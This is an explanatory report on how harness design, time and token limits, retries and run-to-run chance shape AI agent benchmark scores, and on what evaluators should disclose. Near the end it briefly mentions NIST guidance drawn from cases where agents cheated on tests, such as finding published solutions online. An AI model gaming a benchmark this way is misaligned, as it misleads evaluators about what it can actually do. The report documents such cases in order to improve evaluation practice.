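Li and colleagues found a reversal between two recent models. They tested five models in four harnesses on three benchmarks, and also ran Claude in Claude Code and GPT in Codex. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, all with the same eight-hour limit:

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead |
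| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% | 7.9 |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% | −12.7 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% | −17.5 |
| PI | 30.2% | 60.3% | −30.2 |

Each model attempted each task once. Claude's lead in OpenHands is only five tasks, which could easily be chance, so the evidence that Claude is really ahead there is weak. The change in the gap is much more secure. It moves by 38 points between OpenHands and PI, about three times the standard error if the four scores are treated as independent. (The comparison is the most extreme in the table, which makes it look somewhat stronger than it is.)

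The harnesses differ in many ways. OpenHands stops after 500 steps and never compacts the history, while PI has no turn limit and compacts when the window is nearly full. PI gives the model four tools, and the DeepSeek Harness gives it 26. The researchers added a countdown to openJiuwen that shows the agent its remaining time before every call. The study therefore measures how well each model works with a whole harness, and Li and colleagues say that it doesn't isolate the effect of any one component.

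Judging by their logs, a single default setting can favour one model. PI puts no time limit on commands, and 34 runs on two of the benchmarks got stuck in a command that never returned. GPT-6 Astra sets its own time limit on more than half of its commands in PI, which protects it from getting stuck this way. This is consistent with GPT's high score in PI, though it doesn't by itself explain Claude's low one.

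In one image-editing task, Kimi K3 started GIMP without telling it to quit, so the program waited for input indefinitely. In PI, the agent received no further response, and the run ended at the 40-minute deadline with no output file. In openJiuwen, the same mistake produced an error after 300 seconds. The agent worked out what had gone wrong, found that the finished image already existed, checked it and passed. The failure in PI is therefore not evidence that Kimi can't recover from such mistakes, because the agent had no chance to try.

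### What other comparisons isolate

*UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) moved seven benchmarks into one harness with a cap of 20 steps, keeping each benchmark's own rules for success. It then compared the results with the scores the benchmarks' creators had reported. Scores changed substantially in both directions. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained 26.6 points on a set of database tasks, mainly because the new harness made fewer errors in reading the model's commands. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 11 to 36 points on three sets of customer-service tasks.

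The order of two models also reversed on τ-bench Retail, in which an agent serves a shop's customers:

| | Original harness | Shared harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 61.2% | 28.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.0% | 55.7% |

The shared harness changed the prompts, tool-call format, error handling and stopping rules all at once, so it is unclear which change caused the reversal. After reading some of the runs, Zhu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o's wordier responses delayed its tool calls or broke the expected format. These are old models, and newer ones have had more training on tool calls. Still, few people would conclude from the second column that GPT-3.5 Turbo is the better model. Both models had the same settings, which apparently suited GPT-4o badly.

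A smaller comparison in the same study comes closer to isolating one setting. For each model, the researchers kept the harness fixed and replaced live web access with stored copies of the reference pages. On one set of research questions, Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 26.3% to 33.3% and GPT-4o mini's from 30.6% to 68.3%, widening the gap between them from 4 points to 35. The stored copies were also cleaner than the live pages, so the effect reflects both the agent's access to the evidence and how the evidence was presented.

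The Holistic Agent Leaderboard is much larger, with 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. All runs used the same testing software, which removes many accidental differences in how researchers launch agents and count costs. But most of the benchmarks had only one harness, so the evidence about harnesses comes from just a few. On Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, Claude models did better in the Browser-Use harness and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, which relies on screenshots. The two harnesses also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of how an agent sees a page.

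Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, kept more things fixed. They ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks, with nearly identical instructions and 15 minutes per task. Each model's success rate varied by at most 8 percentage points across the harnesses. Two harnesses capped runs at 40 turns, while the third, OpenCode, had no cap. Between 12% and 29% of OpenCode's runs went past 40 turns, so the comparison reflects differences in turn limits as well as in harness design.

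The study's main result is that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, the harness that used the fewest. That figure is probably much too high. Goose's reported totals come to about 13,000 tokens per task over 18 turns, or roughly 700 per turn. Even mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness, sends about 800 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions on every turn, before any history. Goose's total therefore seems to leave out most of the text it resends each turn, and Vats and Golev list differences in how tokens are counted as one possible cause of the gap. OpenCode used only 1.4 to 1.8 times as many tokens per solved task as the remaining harness, OpenHands.

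### How much is chance

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much an agent's score varies when the settings stay the same. They used 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, with ten full passes for each combination of model, harness and sampling setting. The best and worst of the ten passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. The variation remained when they set the models to always choose the most likely next token. Small numerical differences in the servers can still change a word, and one changed word can lead the agent to open a different file.

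The typical standard deviation across runs was 1.5 points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. A lead of 2 or 3 points from one run each is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better. The researchers calculated that reliably detecting a true difference of 2 points takes about nine runs per agent, while a difference of 1 point takes 36 and a difference of 5 points takes two.

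Smaller benchmarks are noisier. If the tasks are similar, the standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so a 50-task benchmark would have a standard deviation of nearly 5 points per run. That makes the 8-point difference in Vats and Golev's study hard to distinguish from chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) used only 15 tasks. It found that a model's scores differed by up to 27 points across four harnesses, but rerunning one combination of model and harness changed its score by 13 points.

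Chance also makes one of the most striking results in favour of reversals weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues tested three closely matched models in three harnesses on 100 coding problems, with two runs each. They compared every pair of models in every pair of harnesses, and the order reversed in six of nine comparisons. But the leads were mostly 3 points or less. If the three models had been exactly equal, chance would still have reversed the order in 4.5 of the nine comparisons on average. The study gives better evidence that harnesses affect scores, since moving from the most basic harness to the most elaborate added 8.5 to 13 points for every model.

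Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, made the comparison that most of this research lacks. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and also reran the same combinations unchanged. On the 45 hardest usable problems in SWE-bench Verified, these are the shares of tasks that passed in one run and failed in the other:

| What changed between the two runs | Tasks with a different outcome (median) |
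| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 13% |
| The harness | 13% |
| The model | 26% |

No harness was consistently best across models. Two large differences stood out, in opposite directions. On a set of 445 easier problems, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. OpenCode doesn't ask a model to continue when a response reaches the maximum length, and 33 of the 34 runs that ended that way failed. On the hard problems, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent.

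These small effects seem to conflict with the 38-point change that Li and colleagues found. One likely reason is that Liu and Han gave all three harnesses the same step limit, cut off their internet access, and aligned the point at which the history is compacted, while Li and colleagues left turn limits and context rules at each harness's defaults. Liu and Han's matching was incomplete, since Mini-SWE-agent has no compaction and time limits still differed in places. The tasks differ too. A bug fix in SWE-bench Verified takes far less work than most tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, so the harness has fewer chances to affect the result. If the matched limits are the main reason, much of what researchers call a harness effect comes from settings that an evaluator could align. No study has yet tested this by running the same harnesses on the same tasks with and without matched limits.

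### One harness for all, or the best for each

Evaluators disagree about how to compare models. Some want every model to run in the same harness, which removes differences in settings and lets outsiders repeat the test. It also stops a company from gaining an advantage by working for months on its own harness. According to Zhang and colleagues, Epoch AI has recommended mini-SWE-agent for this purpose, while noting that even a simple harness contains choices that interact with the models.

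The main objection to a common harness is that it can be unfair to one of the models. DeepSWE-Preview's developers trained it in R2E-Gym, where it drew level with Devstral 2. A leaderboard built on R2E-Gym would have looked neutral but hidden the 32-point lead that Devstral 2 held in another harness. The gap closed mostly because Devstral 2 did badly in R2E-Gym, while DeepSWE-Preview scored only 3 points higher there than in the other harness.

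A shared harness can also understate what all the models can do. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, models scored lower with a general-purpose harness than with one built for the task in 11 of 12 comparisons on the small version of SWE-bench Verified, and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce research results. Kapoor and colleagues found that the general-purpose harness was usually cheaper but substantially less accurate.

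The alternative is to run each model in the harness that suits it best. This comes closer to measuring what a model can do, but some harnesses then get more engineering effort than others. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of its models and did lighter work for the others. If a model with a heavily tuned harness beats one with a lightly tuned harness, the extra engineering could be the reason.

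Picking a model's best score from several harnesses also tends to overstate its ability, because scores vary by chance. Suppose four harnesses are equally good for a model, and an evaluator tries each once on 63 tasks. If scores vary as much as Bjarnason and colleagues measured, adjusted for the number of tasks, the highest of the four will be about 4 points too high on average. The score of a model tested in only one harness is not inflated in this way.

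Evaluators also can't assume that a company's own harness is the best one for its model. In Li and colleagues' study, Claude did best in Claude Code on two of three benchmarks, and GPT didn't do best in Codex on any of them. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the gap between the two models depends heavily on how their harnesses are chosen. When both use the same harness, the result ranges from an 8-point lead for Claude to a 30-point lead for GPT, depending on the harness. GPT leads by 6 points when each model runs in its maker's harness, and by 3 points, or two tasks, when each runs in the harness where it scored highest.

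Testing two models in a common harness shows which works better under the stated conditions, while testing each in its best harness shows which can achieve more with good engineering, provided that both get similar effort. For Claude and GPT on these tasks, the second approach seems more informative, because the 30-point gap nearly disappears when Claude is run outside PI and so reflects PI more than Claude. A common harness is more useful for tracking many models cheaply over time, if readers don't treat small gaps as general facts about the models.

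### When the harness is part of the product

Some people reject the dispute because customers buy Claude Code or Codex as a whole, harness included. If a company wants to know which product fixes more of its bugs, a better harness is a good reason for one product to win, not a confound. Vats and Golev therefore want leaderboards to rank pairs of harness and model instead of models alone.

Zhang and colleagues accept comparisons between models in different harnesses for deciding which product to use, but they object to reading the results as a ranking of models. If Codex with GPT beats Claude Code with Claude, a customer can reasonably choose Codex, but a company that plans to build its own harness can't conclude from that result that it should choose GPT.

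Even when a test compares products, only the settings that come with a product count as part of that product. A time limit, slow server or small memory allowance that customers would never encounter is part of the test setup, so it can still distort the result.

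## How to choose, match and report the settings

An evaluator who has measured how an agent's score rises with its budget has to decide what to publish. A single number is easier to read than a curve, but there are several ways to calculate one, and each measures something different.

### From a curve to a number

In a July 2026 note, METR collects the ways to summarise such curves. It writes $s_A(x)$ for the agent's score when it can spend $x$ (money, tokens or time), and $s_H(x)$ for a person's score for the same spending. The inverse $s_A^{-1}(\bar{s})$ is the smallest amount the agent needs to reach a target score $\bar{s}$.

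| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score at a fixed expenditure | $s_A(\bar{x})$ | What does the agent achieve with this budget? |
| Score at a plateau | $s_A(x)$ where the slope falls below a chosen value | What does it achieve once more spending hardly helps? |
| Expenditure at a fixed score | $s_A^{-1}(\bar{s})$ | What does this level of performance cost? |
| Returns to expenditure | $\frac{ds_A}{d\ln x}$ or $\frac{d\ln s_A}{d\ln x}$ | How much does extra spending help? |
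| Expenditure-adjusted score | $\hat{s}$ such that $U(\hat{s},0)=\max_x U(s_A(x),x)$ | How good is the agent after subtracting its cost? |
| Continuous time horizon | $s_H^{-1}(s_A(\bar{x}))$ | How much would a person need to match the agent? |
| Expenditure horizon | $\sup\{x: s_A(x)\ge s_H(x)\}$ | Up to what budget does the agent keep up with a person who has the same budget? |
| Expenditure saving | $\max_x\{s_H^{-1}(s_A(x))-x\}$ | How much can the agent save compared with a person? |
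| Relative cost | $s_H^{-1}(\bar{s})\,/\,s_A^{-1}(\bar{s})$ | How many times as much does a person cost for the same score? |

The function $U$ expresses how a user trades score against money. METR's better-known time horizon is a coarser version of the continuous time horizon. In METR's version, the agent passes a task if it matches the score a person reached in a known time, and the horizon is the task length at which the agent's pass rate is 50%. The continuous version makes better use of the data, but it requires measuring a person's score at many budgets instead of one.

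Suppose two agents and a person solve these percentages of a set of tasks at different budgets per task:

| | \$1 | \$2 | \$4 | \$8 | \$16 | \$32 | \$64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent A | 40 | 50 | 56 | 59 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Agent B | 24 | 34 | 44 | 54 | 64 | 74 | 84 |
| Person | 0 | 2 | 5 | 14 | 32 | 56 | 80 |

A leads B by 12 points with a fixed budget of \$4, but B leads by 4 points with \$16. A's score plateaus at 60, while B's rises by 10 points with every doubling of the budget and shows no plateau. To reach a score of 50, A needs \$2 and B needs about \$6.

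The expenditure-adjusted score depends on what a solved task is worth. If a solved task is worth \$100, each percentage point is worth \$1 per task. A does best at \$4 per task, with an adjusted score of 56 − 4 = 52, and B does best at \$16, with 64 − 16 = 48. If a solved task is worth \$1,000, B scores higher, at 77.6 to A's 58.4.

A person would need \$32 to match what A achieves with \$4, which is \$28 more and eight times as much. A does at least as well as the person on budgets up to about \$36. B still does better than the person at \$64, so its expenditure horizon is above the tested range.

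METR considers a single score good enough if the curve flattens early, though it doesn't say which measure is best in general. If the curve doesn't flatten early, publishing the curve itself is safest, since readers can work out most of the other measures from it. AISI recommends publishing curves whenever performance may still be rising, and now tests frontier models at several budgets. One set of runs with a large budget can supply the whole curve if agents don't pace themselves to the budget.

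METR also says that expenditure on the curve should include everything the run consumes, such as the cost of experiments the agent carries out, and not only the model's tokens. If reliability matters a great deal, a percentage can hide most of the progress, so METR suggests using $-\log_{10}(1-p)$, the "number of nines", which doubles when the success rate $p$ rises from 90% to 99%.

Evaluators sometimes choose a tight budget deliberately, to spread out the models' scores. METR quotes AISI as saying it kept a cap of 2.5 million tokens on its hacking puzzles because success rates would otherwise be too high to calculate a time horizon. This is sensible as long as the evaluator publishes the cap with the horizon.

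### Calibrating a limit with headroom

An evaluator who wants a limit that doesn't affect the score can find one by experiment:

1. Run every task with far more time, memory and tokens than any agent should need.
2. Record what each run used by the time it finished, and whether it succeeded.
3. Work out the score at a series of lower limits.
4. Choose the lowest limit at which the score is practically the same as with ample resources.
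5. Run the benchmark again with that limit, and check that few runs reach it.

Suppose 120 of 200 runs succeed with a ceiling of 24 hours, a score of 60%. If 84 of the successful runs finish within one hour, 102 within two, 114 within four and 119 within eight, the score would be 42% with a one-hour limit, 51% with two hours, 57% with four and 59.5% with eight. Eight hours is therefore a reasonable limit, while four is too short because it lowers the score by three percentage points. These estimates assume that agents would work the same way under a shorter limit, but agents that know their deadline may pace themselves differently.

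Counting the runs that reach the limit, using the logs, is a more sensitive check than comparing two scores, because chance makes that comparison unreliable. If scores vary as much as Bjarnason and colleagues measured on 500 tasks, the score from a single pass over 66 tasks has a standard deviation of about 4 points, so a tight limit could lower it by several points without anyone noticing. If the logs show that 1% of runs reach the limit, loosening it can add at most about 1 point, under the assumptions given earlier for stopped runs.

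The flat eight-hour limit in Terminal-Bench 4.0 came from a calibration of this kind, which also covered processors and memory. Frontier models now rarely or never run out of time. Claude Sonnet 5 is an exception. It sometimes reached the time limit or the cap on output tokens, and its leaderboard run used 21.6 billion tokens, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The maintainers hadn't switched on a setting that allows longer responses, which might have helped. A limit can therefore be loose for most models and still bind for one, so an evaluator should calibrate with the slowest model in the comparison. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AGIBenchmark*, did this for their test of 15 openly available models, deriving the time limits from the slowest. They also raised the limit on output length after seeing that it cut off responses. (This is a different team from the one behind UniACE.)

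Terminal-Bench's maintainers say they followed the method from Anthropic's hardware experiment, but their aims were slightly different. Anthropic recommends giving each container a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher ceiling, close enough together that the scores at the two levels differ only by chance. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a ceiling of three times the recommended amount met this test, but it would fail the test in step 4 because scores kept rising above that level. Anthropic's method suits a benchmark meant to reward economical solutions, and the five steps suit one meant to show what agents can do when resources aren't a constraint.

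Changing a limit makes old results obsolete, and Terminal-Bench now has a rule for this. Its version numbers have three parts:

| What changes | Example | What to do with old results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First number | New tasks, or different time and memory limits | Run the agents again |
| Second number | A fix to the grader | Grade the old work again |
| Third number | Better documentation | Keep the results |

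This is why the update became 4.0 instead of 3.1. The update also removed eight tasks and fixed 19 others, so the difference between a model's 3.0 and 4.0 scores doesn't measure the effect of the new time limit.

### A minimum disclosure

Published results often leave out even the basic limits. Of about 60 results that McFadyen and colleagues looked at, 69% didn't document a token budget, 77% a time limit and 93% a turn cap. Some of these tests may not have had such a limit, but readers can't tell whether there was no limit or it just wasn't reported.

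*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) scores twelve well-known benchmark papers 0, 0.5 or 1 on how well they disclose each of five items: the benchmark's identity, the harness (including its stopping rule), the model's settings, the cost, and a breakdown of failures. Moghadasi and Ghaderi began the audit after they spent an afternoon on two reports that differed by about 10 points for the same model on SWE-bench Verified and still couldn't tell which to use. The eight papers on agents averaged 0.38, and the four on older question-and-answer tests averaged 0.66. None of the eight disclosed the cost of running the models. One person did the scoring, and some zeros were debatable. For example, the original SWE-bench paper got 0 for its harness partly because it tested models without one.

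The table below shows what a sufficient disclosure could look like. The middle column describes an invented test. The last column gives the same items for BrowseComp, taken from a guide by Li, at Anthropic, to reproducing Claude's published search scores.

| Item | Invented test | Anthropic's guide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Version of 3 November 2026; high reasoning effort; up to 64,000 output tokens per call | Claude Sonnet 5; maximum effort; up to 64,000 output tokens per call |
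| Tasks | 120 tasks, version 2.1, five attempts each | 1,266 questions; no number of attempts |
| Time | 4 hours of clock time per attempt; 10 minutes per command | No cap on the attempt; up to 60 minutes' wait for the next part of a response |
| Turns | 300 calls to the model | 100 requests, each of which can include many tool calls |
| Tokens | 20 million, counting everything the model reads and writes | 3 million |
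| What the agent knows | Its time and token limits; it can check a clock | Its token budget |
| Rule at the limit | The harness grades the files as they stand | An error, which scores zero |
| Context | Compaction from 150,000 to 30,000 tokens (depth 0.8); the last 10 turns stay word for word | Compaction at 200,000 tokens; a summary replaces the earlier history and repeats the question |
| Tool outputs | 30,000 characters per result; the agent can page through the rest | Web pages stay in a sandbox; the agent sees what its code prints |
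| Hardware | 4 processor cores; 16 GB of memory guaranteed, 48 GB at most | No figures |
| Retries | 5 per failed request; a new attempt only after a machine fault | 20 per failed request |
| Grader | Hidden tests, version 2.1 | A fixed model, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Attempts ended by each limit | Time 4.5%, tokens 1.0%, turns 0.2% | No figures |

Readers can use the last row to judge how far to trust the score. Suppose the agent passed 366 of its 600 attempts, or 61%. Limits ended 34 attempts, and in four of these the unfinished work passed anyway. The other 30 might have passed with looser limits, so the score could have been as high as 396 out of 600, or 66%.

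Anthropic's guide is much better than most published descriptions because it includes working code. Readers can see the exact instruction for the summary, which a table would probably leave out, but they can't tell how often the cap of 100 requests ended an attempt. It is also unclear which tokens count toward the budget. Li describes it as a budget for the model's output, but also says that a task with a budget of 1 million tokens fits in a context window of the same size, which would make sense only if tool results counted too. Either way, Li probably counts tokens differently from McFadyen and colleagues, who count the history again on every turn.

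The guide also shows why one set of settings per company isn't enough. Anthropic used compaction for its BrowseComp score but not for its latest published score on DeepSearchQA, another search benchmark.

Some recent papers handle individual items well. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gives its agents 10 hours and 5 million tokens, and explains that an output token counts as two new input tokens and a cached input token as a tenth of one. Agents can check how much of each limit remains. At the Sonnet 5.5 prices quoted earlier, an output token costs five times as much as a new input token, so this budget doesn't closely track spending. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) sets a cap of 40 turns and reports that Claude used 3 to 9 and GPT-4.1 used 3 to 28, so readers know the cap never ended a run. *DISCERN* (2026), a test of scientific reasoning, discloses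 that the budgets for GLM-5.3 and GPT-6 Astra were not strictly matched to those of earlier models. The comparison is still flawed, but readers know not to rely on small differences.

### Controls for a comparison

A fair comparison requires budgets that use the same unit and cover the same range. McFadyen and colleagues matched budgets this way and ran every model on every benchmark with and without feedback, so they could check whether feedback helped on some benchmarks and not on others.

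To find out how a setting affects a comparison of two models, an evaluator has to change it for both models while keeping everything else fixed. Testing two time limits therefore takes four combinations of model and limit. With four settings that have two values each, there are 32 combinations to test across both models, or 16,000 runs at 500 runs per combination. Changing one setting at a time from a common starting point takes only 10 combinations, or 5,000 runs.

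Changing one setting at a time takes fewer runs than testing every combination, but it can miss effects that appear only when two settings change together. For example, truncating tool outputs may only make an agent take more turns, but if the turn cap is also lowered, the agent may run out of turns before it finishes the task. A practical compromise is to change settings one at a time first, then test the few pairs that seem likely to interact.

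Repeated runs show whether an apparent effect is real. The change in the gap between two models depends on four scores, one for each model under each setting, and each score varies by chance. With five passes over 500 tasks for each score, and the variation that Bjarnason and colleagues found, the standard error of that change is 1.5 × √(4/5), or about 1.3 points. Changes of less than roughly 2.7 points could then easily be chance. Anthropic advises running tests on several days and at several times of day. Alternating between the models also helps, because slow servers then affect both.

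Evaluators shouldn't tune their settings on the tasks they use for the final score. If they try ten compaction thresholds and publish the best result, part of that result is luck. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) recommends trying out settings on a handful of tasks. As a rule of thumb, it suggests tuning on 70 to 80% of the tasks and keeping the rest for the final score. On a small agent benchmark, this makes the score imprecise. A benchmark of 100 tasks would leave about 25 for the final test, and a score near 50% on 25 tasks has a standard error of 10 points.

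### Stopped, failed or broken

Evaluators should use the logs to sort unsuccessful runs into at least three groups: the agent finished but failed the task, a limit stopped it, or something outside the agent broke. Evaluation software doesn't always make the difference obvious. UK AISI's Inspect, for example, doesn't count reaching a limit as an error. It ends the run early and grades it, nearly always as incorrect. But the log records the number of turns, the token limit and how many tokens the agent used, so evaluators can find these runs afterwards.

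Runs that end for different reasons need different rules. *AGIBenchmark* reports runs that hit the time limit separately, and uses the reason a run ended to identify failed requests and badly formatted responses. *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* (2026) repeats runs interrupted by an infrastructure fault but keeps runs that exhaust their budget in the total. A repair that passes the tests still counts, even if the agent had used all its requests.

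Repeating the wrong group of runs can inflate a score. If an agent succeeds 60% of the time, repeating every failure once raises its score to 84%. Dropping the stopped runs also distorts the score, because those runs tend to be on harder tasks. The same paper therefore keeps one valid attempt per task instead of the best of several.

It can be hard to tell a fault from a slow agent. McFadyen and colleagues repeated any run in which a single model call took more than 90 minutes. That seems reasonable, since a call that long has probably stalled. A two-minute threshold would give slow models extra attempts at hard problems.

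Li warns that when an agent exceeds its allowance of web searches, the request still succeeds, and the message about the limit appears only inside a tool result. If many agents run at once, the score can fall without any recorded error. Li recommends searching the transcripts for such messages whenever a score is surprisingly low.

Faults can also reduce the number of problems tested. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* mentions that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems. The missing 23 are 4.6% of the benchmark, which is more than the gap in scores between many neighbouring models.

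### What official guidance asks for

The most relevant American guidance is AI 800-2, a draft that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2026 and took comments on until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as a set of voluntary, preliminary practices for testing language models and agents. It covers choosing a benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. In July the International Network's guidance still cited the draft.

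According to The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), NIST's draft treats the harness as a setting to document and discusses agents' budgets in tokens, time and money, as well as when to stop an open-ended task. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) says the draft asks evaluators to document their protocol, consider publishing results for individual tasks, and qualify their claims, and that it lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

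NIST's draft presents the number of attempts per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want it to make several attempts a basic requirement, and they use five in their own research. Of two agents with the same average score, one may always fail the same tasks while the other fails different ones each time. This matters to users because a company can keep an agent away from tasks it always fails, but can't do so when the failures change from run to run.

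The International Network brings together government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. In its document, it asks evaluators to keep full logs and record the model version, provider, exact version of the test code and all protocol settings. It also says that grading should always be the same for every model, but that how strictly to standardise the prompts and model settings used to generate answers depends on the purpose of the test. This position is compatible with both sides of the dispute over a common harness.

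The document doesn't formally cover tests of agents, although the Network says many of its practices apply to them. For problems specific to agents, it refers readers to sources including NIST's draft and METR's example protocol. Its advice on version numbers is also less precise than Terminal-Bench's. It reserves the first number for significant changes to a test's design and the second for "additions or adjustments", so an evaluator could reasonably call a longer time limit an adjustment and keep comparing old results with new ones.

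The Network notes that the European code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. An evaluator would struggle to show reproducibility without recording most of the items in the table above.

NIST has also published advice based on cases in which agents cheated on its tests. One suggestion is that each benchmark should have standard rules for what agents may and may not do. An agent with internet access, for example, may find a published solution instead of working one out. Any disclosure should therefore state whether the agent had internet access, along with the limits.

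Researchers have proposed reporting more. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes that evaluators report, at a minimum, the harness (including its context policy and retries), repeated trials, costs and delays, how often people intervened, and how serious the failures were. The minimum also includes archiving the agents' actions, as far as privacy and security allow. For teams of agents, the paper calls for a total budget equal to that of a strong single agent, since otherwise a team may win just by using more tokens.

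### Objections

The most practical objection is cost. Running nine models on nine benchmarks for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost about \$40,000, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. That is less than \$2 per run, but the cost of putting one agent through a whole benchmark varied by a factor of around 10,000. Longer tasks are more expensive. AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on work that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. Most evaluators can't afford a generous budget for week-long tasks.

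An evaluator can learn most of what a large budget would reveal, with less compute, by running everything with a moderate budget, saving the state of each run that hits the limit, and continuing only those runs. In the invented test above, that would mean extending 30 attempts instead of repeating 600. The rule for continuing runs has to be the same for every model, and the evaluator should fix it before seeing any scores. AISI is also working on finding the smallest budget at which an agent stops reaching harder tasks, and on forecasting high-budget scores from lower-budget runs. Whether such forecasts work is still an open question, and they could easily fail when a new model starts solving tasks that no low-budget run ever solved.

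A second objection is that when only the score counts, a generous budget gives developers an incentive to spend more by letting an agent retry until something works. *AI Agents That Matter* argues that a narrow focus on accuracy had already produced needlessly complex and costly agents, and that researchers had drawn mistaken conclusions about where the gains came from. This is a good argument against publishing a high-budget score alone, but a weak one against measuring it, because an evaluator can publish the cost next to it or use the expenditure-adjusted score.

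Full disclosure also takes work, and small evaluators have less time and money for it. The International Network leaves open which of its practices they should put first. Most of the table takes little effort to report, since the limits, the context policy and the retry rule are already in the harness's configuration, and the share of stopped runs can be counted from the logs. Repeated runs take more time and money, as does releasing transcripts, because somebody has to check them for private data and for answers that would spoil the benchmark. An evaluator who can report only part of the list should therefore start with the limits, their units and the number of runs that reached them, so that readers can see whether a score might mainly reflect a limit.

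No single budget suits every reader of a result. *AI Agents That Matter* similarly argues that benchmarks have often failed to distinguish the needs of people who develop models from those of people who build products with them. In the example with two agents, a company that can spend \$4 per task should choose A. A safety evaluator who wants to know what a well-funded attacker could do should worry more about B and note that its score was still rising at \$64. If the evaluator publishes only the \$4 scores, B looks less capable than A.
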